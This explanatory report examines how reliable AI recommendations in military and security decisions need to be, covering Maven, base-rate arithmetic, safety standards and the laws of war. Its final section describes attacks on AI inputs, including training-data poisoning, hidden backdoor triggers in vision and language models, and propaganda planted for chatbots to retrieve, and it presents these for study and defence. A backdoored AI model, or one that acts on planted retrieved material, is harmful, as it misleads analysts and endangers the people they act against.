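# Trusting AI Recommendations in Security Decisions When Inputs Are Attacked or Biased

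## AI recommendations in security decisions

An AI recommendation is a program's output that points a person towards an action, such as treating an aircraft as hostile, searching a traveller or sending someone to look at a vehicle. Software that produces such outputs is called a decision-support system. It supplies a classification, score, ranking or written assessment, and a person decides what to do about it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces these systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees that people wrote by hand. Such a program might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, an example from *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), and it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems learn patterns from large collections of examples. They handle video, speech and free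 text better than hand-written rules do, but people often struggle to follow how they get from input to output.

### From image to action

When a drone films a vehicle on a road, the source data are the video, the time and place, the camera's angle, and any existing records on the road and the compound at the end of it. A computer-vision model trained on many labelled images scores how closely each patch of a frame resembles the categories in its training data. When the score for one patch passes a set threshold, the software draws a box around the vehicle and adds a label such as "military truck".

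That label is a classification. It becomes a recommendation when it suggests an action, for instance when the truck goes onto a list of proposed targets or an analyst is assigned to follow it. A person then reviews the recommendation by looking at the footage and comparing it with other intelligence, and accepts, corrects or rejects it. The final step is the action, which may be a patrol, a strike, more surveillance, or nothing.

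An error can enter at any of these links and pass unnoticed through the rest. If the files list the compound as an army base but the army left years ago, the model can be right about the truck and the recommendation still wrong. A reviewer who sees only the box and the label can check the model's work but not the file. A label that a tired analyst wrongly accepts can also shape later ones if the analyst's judgement goes back into the AI. Rear Admiral Michael Baker of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, described this routine in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. The agency runs computer vision over an image first, the analyst adds a judgement, and the agency feeds that judgement back into its AI systems.

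The easiest step to overlook is the model's choice of which vehicles to flag, since nobody reviews the ones it leaves out. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS, a Washington research institute, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, a figure repeated in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* At that volume, software has to choose what people look at. Reviewers at least see false positives (harmless things flagged as threats), but they usually don't see false negatives (real threats missed).

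### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented system that covers the whole chain is the US military's Maven. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-integration company Palantir took over as the main contractor. The wider Maven programme includes the models that recognise targets, while the Maven Smart System is the software platform on which people see and use their output.

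CSIS describes the platform as a single map-based display that combines drone video, satellite and radar imagery, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024, it drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Vision models mark possible targets in live feeds with a yellow box, and users confirm or correct the labels. When a user selects a detected target, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, based on time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches its effect in the same interface. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, this process previously took eight or nine systems, and people moved detections from one to the next.

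Language-model tools let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, analyze documents they upload, and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude was the first model to power these tools. After a contract dispute in 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months, so the underlying model may change while the interface stays much the same.

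Every US combatant command was using the Maven platform by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its units that October (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Army instructors have been preparing a standard eight-hour operator course.

The platform's most visible effect is on pace. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using it matched the output of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets, an average of one every 86 seconds. Much of the checking was probably done beforehand, but the time spent on that work had also shrunk. Staff once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets.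 The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) cites officials who said Maven had condensed much of that work into several minutes. One of that day's targets was a school in the town of Minab that US records still listed as a military site.

CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The figures in its analysis do not establish that, because they measure speed and headcount, not how often the labels are right.

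### Other uses

Other armed forces have comparable tools. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which generated targeting recommendations in Gaza, and Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield sensor data. In China, a private firm claimed to have located more than 100 US warships by cross-checking public ship and flight data, though US officials who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications.

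Intelligence analysts also use general-purpose chatbots. More than 1.3 million people in the US defence department have used its chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. A chatbot's prose recommendation is harder to check than a box drawn around an object in an image, because the reader can't see at a glance what evidence it is based on. In the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because a chatbot had wrongly identified nuclear components in its cargo.

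Air-defence crews have relied on decision-support systems for decades to detect and identify objects in the sky in time to respond. Face-search software compares a photograph with a large collection and returns likely matches. Clearview AI, which offered its service to Ukraine during the war with Russia, says it holds 10 billion images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues note that the system's overall reliability remains unclear. Border agencies use software to compare travellers with their passport photographs and to score people and cargo for inspection. Airport software marks suspicious shapes in X-ray images of luggage. Cyber-defence teams receive far more alerts from their networks than they can read, so they use software to rank the alerts and start with the highest-ranked ones.

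### Why a recommendation is wrong

A wrong label on the truck can have quite different origins, and it looks the same on the screen whichever applies.

Ordinary errors come from neither attack nor bias. Their causes include blurred images, poor light, lookalike objects and outdated records. Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 alerts in which Flock Safety cameras had flagged a car as stolen or linked to a felony, and found that the software had misread the plate in 71% of them (Davis Vanguard, *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts*, 2026). That figure is a share of alerts, not of all the plates the cameras read. Flock replied that its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly under optimal conditions. If errors affect characters independently, a 96% rate per character means that about one in four seven-character plates is misread. Outdated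 data can also cause errors when the camera reads the plate correctly. Auditors in the Los Angeles police found that officers had stopped 161 innocent people in two months, largely because of outdated or inaccurate data from other jurisdictions (Sims, *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong*).

Bias is error that falls in a consistent direction, or more heavily on one group, place or kind of object. For example, a vehicle model that learned what a "military truck" is from footage of an armed group that drives a common make of pickup would keep flagging farmers who own the same pickup, and more footage wouldn't correct the mistake. Text models can also be biased. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, warned that Chinese military analysts may produce less objective assessments if they use models built to conform to Communist Party ideology.

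In an attack, an opponent deliberately causes the system to err. The truck's owner might disguise it, park a decoy a mile away, or plant a false report for a language model to find. The same Recorded Future analysis warns that Western analysts face this danger too, because Chinese counterintelligence could use generative AI to produce convincing fakes that mislead them.

The distinction matters because past performance has to be read differently in each case. A carefully measured rate of ordinary error is a fair guide to next month as long as conditions hold. A biased system's overall error rate can be accurate and still hide which people or places the errors fall on. Under attack, the old rate may be of little use, because the opponent chooses when to attack and which case to target. The causes also interact. An opponent who discovers that a model overlooks trucks under striped tarpaulins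 can hide trucks that way without tampering with anything.

### What makes security work harder

Like security organisations, banks face opponents who adapt, as fraudsters change their methods every time a filter improves. But a bank hears from customers within weeks, learns which payments were fraudulent, and can often refund the money. Security organisations frequently lack both that feedback and a comparable way to repair the harm.

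In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the strike killed two men and that a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said that they were farm labourers on their way home from work, but the US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the strike depended on whether the people in it were a threat, and the public still has no agreed answer to that question.

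Cases like this damage the historical record and also make a system's reliability harder to measure, because a case with no established answer can't be counted as right or wrong. The missing cases aren't random. Vehicles that the software ignored are rarely checked again, and when a strike goes ahead, the organisation that ordered it often holds most of the evidence about whether it was a mistake. A success rate computed from the confirmed cases can easily make the system look more reliable than it is.

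The harm done by acting wrongly also matters. Nobody can undo a missile strike, while a needless bag search delays a traveller by ten minutes. Roseville's plate readers were wrong more often than right in the alerts that mattered, yet the department knows of no wrongful stop or arrest that resulted, because its officers must verify each alert independently before they act. The check is easy, and the photograph shows whether the alert is right. Few targeting decisions can be checked so easily or against such clear evidence.

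### Reliability, trust, reliance and delegation

Reliability is how often a system is right under stated conditions of use, including conditions that an adversary has shaped. Flock's 96% figure is for its cameras under the best conditions, but Roseville's cameras used older hardware, were mounted higher and farther away than the company recommends, and pointed only at the rear of cars.

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, while reliance is how the person uses its output. The two differ more often than one might expect. Defense One (2026) reported that researchers at the Wharton business school found people follow a chatbot's judgement even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Asking officers whether they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to learn how they use it.

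Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People err in both directions. Automation bias is following advice that the available evidence contradicts, or missing a problem because no alert sounded. Algorithm aversion is rejecting good advice despite having reason to accept it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead, so more scepticism towards machines would not have prevented the shootdown.

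Delegation means letting the software's output lead to action with little or no human review, and it comes in degrees. An analyst may watch the whole video and treat the boxes the software draws as hints, look only at the boxes, or approve fifty at once. With full delegation, the output triggers the action directly. An organisation can move along this scale without deciding to, by raising the number of boxes per analyst. Nadibaidze and colleagues object to the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens the person's part in the decision, when it sometimes reduces it. Watching for this drift takes staff and planning. US government auditors surveyed ten officials for an October 2026 report, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their AI projects once in use.

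The analyst with the truck on the screen has to judge how much reliance a given recommendation deserves, using the footage and files in the time available. Before the truck appears, commanders and agency heads have to decide how much delegation the setting should allow, for every vehicle the system will ever flag. The strength of a recommendation doesn't settle how much to delegate. A strike on a building where civilians may be sleeping should involve almost no delegation even if the recommendation is well supported, while a weak recommendation can safely trigger a bag search.

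## How reliable a recommendation must be

In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, the action threshold is the probability of being right that a recommendation must exceed before acting on it does less harm, on average, than not acting. Other things being equal, the threshold is higher for a strike than for a bag search, because a mistaken strike does more harm than a needless search.

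### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that a threat is real, C_fa the cost of acting on a false alarm, and C_miss the cost of leaving a real threat alone. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Someone who acts will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × C_fa on average. Someone who holds back pays p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

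p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a miss, p must exceed 0.99. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a needless search, a search is worth making at any probability above one in 1,000, even though nearly everyone searched at that level of suspicion will be innocent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a banking example, in which it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. It also points out that standard learning algorithms, which aim for the highest accuracy, implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. An unadjusted "threat" label from such software therefore weights both mistakes equally, even if the agency considers one worse.

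Correct actions usually do harm too. A strike on a real enemy commander may kill the neighbours. If H is the size of that harm, the threshold becomes C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss − H). It rises with H, and once H is as large as C_miss, no amount of evidence that the target is real justifies the strike. H is larger for a vehicle outside a block of flats than for the same vehicle alone on a desert road, so one threshold for all vehicles will be wrong for many of them.

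People also miscount losses. Elkan's example is a public set of loan data whose cost table charged the bank for turning away a good customer but not for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same either way. A military planner can make the equivalent mistake by counting one thing twice. Suppose a wrong strike is a loss of 20 units and a commander's escape is a loss of 5, which gives a threshold of 0.8. If the planner also counts the commander's death as a gain of 5, the loss from holding back doubles and the threshold drops to 0.67.

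A commander whose threshold for striking is 80% has in effect judged a wrong strike to be four times as bad as a missed one. The formula makes that judgment visible, so others can dispute it, but it doesn't determine how to weigh a stranger's life against a soldier's.

The formula also compares only acting now with not acting. There is often a third choice, keeping the drone over the truck for another hour. If waiting would do little harm and the extra footage might settle the question, waiting can be the best choice even when p is above the threshold.

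### Why most alerts can be false

The p in the formula is the probability that the flagged item is a threat. Sales brochures rarely give this probability, and it can differ greatly from the software's accuracy.

A scanner that catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items can still produce mostly false alerts. If it scans a million items and one in 10,000 is a threat, it will catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag 9,999 harmless items. Only about 1% of the 10,098 alerts staff receive will be real. The scanner is right about 99% of all items, but that figure is no help, since a scanner that never raised an alert would be right about 99.99% of them.

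Whether 1% is good enough depends on the action. At ten minutes a search, staff would spend about 17 hours on needless searches for each threat they found, and most people would accept that to keep a bomb off an aircraft. The same scanner is useless for a strike with a threshold of 0.99 unless its false positives fall from one harmless item in a hundred to about one in a million.

How many alerts are real depends mostly on the base rate, the share of real threats among everything examined. If police use the same scanner only on items that an informant or an earlier inspection has already flagged, and one in ten of those items is a threat, about 92% of alerts are real.

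The same arithmetic affects the scores a model shows beside its labels. Developers often train on a set in which threats are far more common than in the field, because otherwise the model would see too few of them. Elkan derives a correction for the resulting scores. For a model trained on half threats and half harmless items, a score of 0.99 means that such an item is 99 times as likely to turn up among threats as among harmless items. Where only one item in 10,000 is a threat, an item with that score has about a 1% chance of being a threat, but the screen may still show 99%. The correction assumes that only the frequency of threats has changed and that threats and harmless items each look the way they did in training, which is no longer true if an opponent repaints the trucks.

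A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If another scanner with the same error rates examines the 10,098 alerts, about 98 threats and 100 harmless items remain, so roughly half the alerts are now real. A third independent check raises that share to about 99%. But checks are often less independent than they look. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts put the enemy close by, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," he writes. He authorised fire, his men engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The three sources probably weren't independent, because the intercepts had already led everyone to expect an enemy closing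 in.

### Five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in Serpukhov-15, a Soviet early-warning bunker. Satellite data indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and within minutes the count rose to five. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his commander that the system was giving false information. He was right. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as launches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

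Petrov weighed the alarm against what he already believed. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, his superiors had briefed him many times that a US nuclear attack would be massive. "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles," he told The Washington Post, in an account held by the National Security Archive. In base-rate terms, he was comparing how often a war would produce that screen with how often a faulty satellite would. Suppose the chance of a US attack on a given night was one in 100,000, the chance that an attack would show up as only five missiles was one in 100, and the chance of a fault that looked like five missiles was one in 1,000. The alarm would then be 10,000 times likelier to come from a fault than from a war. These numbers are invented, but a fault would still be the likelier cause if they changed greatly.

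Petrov was far less sure than that. He recalled being "only 50/50", and he also relied on the ground radars, which he trusted more than the satellites and which showed nothing. In the first minutes this was weak evidence against an attack, since the radars picked up missiles only well after launch.

Even at 50/50 odds of a real attack, the action threshold supports Petrov's choice. Reporting an attack that wasn't happening risked a nuclear war. If the attack had been real, calling it a fault would have delayed the warning by some minutes, until the radars detected the missiles. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on the country's nuclear forces, told the same reporters that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radars anyway. If so, a false report would have been less dangerous, and Petrov's decision mattered less than the film about him suggests.

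Two features of Petrov's case apply to anyone reviewing a machine's alarm. First, what the reviewer stands to lose can differ from the losses in the formula. Petrov says in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that nobody would have said a word against him if he had passed the attack warning up the chain. Doing so would have been safe for his career but dangerous for everybody else. Second, his reasoning relied on the Americans behaving as Soviet briefings predicted. An opponent who knew that duty officers dismissed small raids could have started with one.

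### Tolerable failure rates

Engineers who build dangerous machines also need to decide how much failure to accept, and they base the limit on how severe the harm could be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for airliner makers, sets lower permitted rates for failures that could do more harm.

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest permitted rate per flight hour |
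|---|---|
| Minor: slightly reduced safety margins, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: significantly reduced margins, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The last figure rests on rough assumptions. In the 1960s, British regulators certifying Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They set a limit of one system-caused disaster per 10 million hours. Because adding up every hazard was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each a hundredth of that limit, or one per billion hours. The FAA kept the number because aircraft designed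 under it have proved acceptably safe. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't accept a calculated one-in-a-billion rate as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Industrial plants use a similar idea called functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Under IEC 61508, the main international standard, engineers first decide what risk is tolerable and then how far a safety device must reduce the existing risk to reach it. The IEC (2022), which issues the standard, describes four grades of device in an overview. The lowest cuts a risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and the highest by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. If a hazard would kill one person every ten years, a device that cuts the risk 80-fold reduces that to one death every 800 years. The IEC's list of uses for the standard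 includes decision-support tools whose wrong results would affect safety.

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) sets out how the military grades hazards in defence equipment of all kinds. It classes any mishap that could kill someone as catastrophic. Its lowest probability class, apart from eliminated hazards, is "improbable", which generally means a chance of less than one in a million. According to a 2005 talk kept by the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, a committee chose that number, which came from munitions work and had seemed unattainable. A catastrophic mishap that unlikely still counts as a medium risk, so someone with the right authority must accept it in writing.

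The Department of Defense's standard does not rate software by its probability of failure, which it describes as "difficult at best" to determine and rules out estimating from historical data. Engineers instead combine the severity of the possible harm with the amount of control the software has to determine how thoroughly they must examine it. A program that gives an operator information needs less scrutiny if no mishap follows when the operator does nothing than if the operator must respond immediately. The same targeting tool can therefore move into a stricter class when its users have less time to think, even if its code hasn't changed. For the two most severe grades of harm, the standard also warns against relying only on procedures and training, which would include an instruction to analysts to double-check every label.

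These methods fit AI only in part. They were developed for parts that wear out at random, whereas an AI model's errors are mostly systematic, so it will mislabel the same image every time. The IEC overview cites a study of 34 control-system incidents in which more than 60% of the failures were built in before the equipment entered service. An opponent can also search for built-in errors. A failure rate per hour is also of little use for software that judges individual cases. On the first day of the Iran war, about 1,000 targets were struck. At that pace, a 1% error rate would mean ten wrong strikes a day, and a rate of one in a million would mean one about every 1,000 days, though proving a rate that low would take more trials than most programmes could run.

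### The law of armed conflict

The law governing attacks in war sets no numerical threshold for reliability. A September 2026 Arab News report on military AI lists the principles that already apply to AI-enabled weapons: distinction between civilians and fighters, proportionality, military necessity and precaution. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out what precaution involves. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and in case of doubt they must treat a person as a civilian. A similar presumption protects houses, schools and places of worship. The United States never ratified the protocol, but since 2023 its own law-of-war manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

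What is feasible depends on the situation. A crew with an hour of fuel left and no one in danger can look again, while a crew under fire may have to decide at once. A 99% score doesn't satisfy the duty if the crew could have looked again but didn't. A commander who checked carefully and was still wrong may have acted lawfully.

The presumption also differs from the cost formula in how it treats valuable targets. In the formula, a more valuable target makes a miss worse and so lowers the threshold. On a plain reading of the treaty, a person of doubtful status is presumed to be a civilian however valuable he would be as a target if the suspicion were true. The target's value counts later, when the commander weighs the expected military gain against harm to bystanders.

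The system's error rate is only background for someone judging a strike afterwards. The strike on the school in Minab killed at least 168 people, most of them children, according to Arab News, and the United States hasn't disclosed whether AI was used. Either way, the legal question would be much the same: whether the attack's planners could feasibly have found out that their records were old.

### Flawless, or better than people?

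The sharpest dispute over reliability is about what standard a system should meet. Some hold that systems used for lethal or irreversible decisions must be nearly flawless, while others hold that the fair test is whether a system performs better than the people it assists.

The first argument for requiring near-flawless recommendations is that if a wrong killing is far worse than a missed target, the probability that a target is legitimate must be close to 1 before anyone attacks. That is very hard to achieve when few of the people screened are legitimate targets. Second, at the same error rate, an army that can check a thousand targets a day will act on more errors than one that can check ten. Third, there is a precedent in aviation, where regulators set a failure limit for flight-control systems and ground aircraft that can't meet it, even if the system fails less often than a tired pilot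 errs.

The counterargument is that grounding an aircraft harms nobody, but an army that shelves its software keeps fighting with people, who also make mistakes. Ramos had elite troops, air support and good communications, and he still got it wrong. If software errs in 2% of cases where people err in 5%, refusing it leads to 30 more wrong decisions per thousand. Irreversible consequences don't always favour restraint either. When a missile is heading for a ship, failing to stop it is as irreversible as firing at a false alarm, so the required reliability is lower. Ramos wants humans to keep every lethal decision in close ground combat, but he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them.

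The best support for the human-baseline view is how people behave under pressure. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that humans who must approve decisions at machine speed will bundle them together, defer to the software or quietly change its settings. They quote a user of Israel's Lavender system who spent 20 seconds on each target and called himself "a stamp of approval". They also suggest that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might choose more compassionately than a person using an AI built only for decision support. Their argument is more about speed than error rates, but it weakens the idea that a human decision is a safe default.

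It also shows that "better than people" is an unclear standard, because it depends on which people are meant. An analyst with a full file and an afternoon is much harder to outperform than an officer with 20 seconds, and the officer had so little time partly because the system produced targets faster than anyone could study them. Using the software may also change the people who use it. Hill and Gerras cite research in which evaluators judged job applicants to be less human when told that an algorithm had picked them. The fair comparison is therefore between the whole process with and without the software.

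A lower error rate can also come with more errors if the number of decisions rises. Arab News reports that analysts using Israel's AI systems went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. If the analysts alone had been wrong 10% of the time, they would have made five mistakes a year, while a system wrong 5% of the time would make five on a day with 100 targets. The extra targets also include many real ones, which may matter a great deal in a war of survival, so judging the system requires weighing total harm against total gain as well as looking at its error rate.

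Reliability also depends on whether errors happen together. Suppose 100 radar posts each have an analyst who raises a false alarm on one day in a hundred, independently of the others. On average, one post is wrong each day, and the chance that ten are wrong on the same day is less than one in a million. If every post instead uses the same model, with the same average error rate, a shared flaw can make them all fail at once. In the extreme case, 99 days pass without a false alarm, and on the hundredth all 100 posts report an attack. Any post that calls a neighbour for confirmation gets it. An opponent who finds one input that fools the model can use it against every post. The FAA gives engineers a similar warning about aviation safety calculations, which often assume that failures are independent when in practice they may not be.

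People share errors too, because they read the same outdated files and sit through the same briefings, as Petrov's superiors and Ramos's platoon did. If engineers find a flaw in a model, they can correct it everywhere at once, which is harder to do with a habit shared by a hundred analysts.

Neither yardstick works well alone. A system should at least beat people on the same cases, including cases an opponent has tampered with, before it advises anyone. That isn't enough for lethal use, because the comparison ignores how many recommendations the system makes and whether its errors cluster. Flawlessness is unattainable, but aviation's ban on single points of failure is achievable and more useful to borrow. For the truck on the road, nobody would strike without at least one piece of evidence that didn't come from the vision model and that the old file couldn't also have corrupted.

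## How adversaries corrupt the inputs

An opponent who wants the truck to go unnoticed often finds it easier to tamper with the labeling software's training data or inputs than to break into the software itself. An adversarial input is one that an opponent has made or altered so that the system errs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker steps in and by what the attacker knows and can reach. The table follows the data from training to the finished recommendation.

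| Point of attack | What the attacker must reach | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of the examples the model learns from | Normal behaviour until a trigger appears |
| Retrieved material | A website or database that the system searches | A fluent answer, often with a source attached |
| The scene | The attacker's own vehicles, or the airwaves near a receiver | A convincing target that isn't there, or nothing |
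| The image or file | The object or file, and usually a copy of the model or one like it | An ordinary picture with a wrong label, or no alert |
| Documents for a language model | Any text the model will read | A normal-looking summary |

### Why average accuracy says little

Suppose a vehicle classifier is right about 99% of ordinary images of both army trucks and civilian vehicles. An army with 50 trucks tests paint schemes on a similar model until it finds one that makes the classifier wrong about its trucks 80% of the time. Over the next month, drones film 10,000 vehicles, including the 50 painted trucks. The classifier makes about 100 errors on the civilian vehicles and 40 on the trucks, so its accuracy for the month is 98.6%. A manager who tracks overall accuracy sees a drop of less than half a point, even though the classifier now correctly identifies only one in five of the army trucks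 that analysts are looking for.

The paint also makes the software's output less reliable. Before the paint, about a third of the "army truck" alerts were correct, and a vehicle the software classified as civilian had roughly a one in 20,000 chance of being an army truck. With the paint, only 9% of alerts are correct, and that chance rises to about one in 250.

The opponent can also keep trying. If each new paint scheme has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. The opponent tests them in private on a copy of the model, so the agency never sees the failed attempts.

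### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

A vision model learns to recognise a truck from labelled examples, so anyone who can slip examples into its training data can teach it something false. The crude form of this attack, called data poisoning, makes the model worse at everything. Researchers showed in 2008 that spam filled with words from legitimate email could make a filter block real messages. Staff tend to notice such attacks because the usual accuracy figures fall.

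A hidden trigger, or backdoor, can corrupt a model without lowering its accuracy on ordinary images. In 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on them. The model learned to connect the patch with the false label but still labelled other images correctly. If an opponent added a white triangle to the roofs of trucks in training images and labelled them civilian, the model would classify every truck with that triangle as civilian. Ordinary testing would miss the problem unless the test images included white triangles. Vassilev and colleagues also describe face-recognition experiments in which the trigger was a pair of sunglasses or earrings.

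Until recently, researchers assumed that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, which for a large language model would be an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

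The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training text in tests with other triggers, one that switched a model from English to German and one that made a model comply with harmful requests.

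The study undermines the idea that the volume of training data protects large models, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to make an intelligence tool misjudge a particular depot. Its main trigger made models produce nonsense, which any operator would notice, and its largest model was much smaller than Meta's biggest Llama 3.1 model from 2024, which has 405 billion parameters. Further training on clean text also weakened the English-to-German trigger, though slowly and unevenly.

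Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Many image collections are lists of links to pictures on other people's servers, so nobody controls the whole set. Classified drone footage is much harder for an adversary to reach, but a military system may start from a model that a company trained on public data. It may also keep learning in the field. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, for example, feeds its analysts' judgements back into its AI.

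The documented field cases all involve systems that kept learning after release. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files, to make it misclassify the whole family. None of these cases involved a hidden trigger, and the evidence for hidden triggers comes from experiments.

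Developers can search the training data for odd examples and remove them. Vassilev and colleagues report that this works better against an attacker who controls a large part of the data than against one who has planted a few well-disguised items. Other methods inspect the finished model, but one of them requires training thousands of models for comparison. Even in principle, nobody can tell a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data without some assumption about the attack. Restricting who can add data and keeping a model from learning automatically from live inputs are more dependable defenses, but they leave developers with less data and a model that adapts more slowly to changes, such as the enemy buying new trucks.

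### Planted material in what the system retrieves

Many language-model tools search a database or the web and base their answers on what they find. An attacker who can get a document into that collection can influence the answers without touching the model. In experiments that Vassilev and colleagues describe, a single crafted document in the database was enough to steer a model's answers.

The best-known attempt to corrupt AI inputs at scale is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It had about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and found in March 2025 that they repeated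 the falsehoods in 33% of their answers, according to The Decoder.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure. They put 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims to four chatbots, several times and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. Their own test was small and was run in English on a single day.

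The two sides also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues found that the Pravda citations came almost entirely from narrow questions that reliable outlets hadn't covered, gaps they call data voids. They conclude that the chatbots lacked good sources and that there was little sign of successful manipulation. They add that ordinary users will rarely encounter the problem, because they would have to ask very specific questions about neglected topics. This explanation is hardly more reassuring than NewsGuard's for intelligence analysts, who routinely ask such questions, for example about a little-known militia or a depot outside a small town. An opponent can publish the only articles on such a subject.

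The warning signs varied across the answers. Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, four used it to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which looks balanced to a hurried reader.

The same pages can end up in training data, where they are harder to deal with. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers train on. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. To test whether models memorise such material, DFRLab gave a Llama 3.1 model the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word.

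Other operations were less successful. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by the Russian campaign Doppelgänger, but the model reproduced none of the content the researchers tested. A Chinese network built its pages so that the text appeared only after a browser ran a script. The archive's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it saved the pages without their text.

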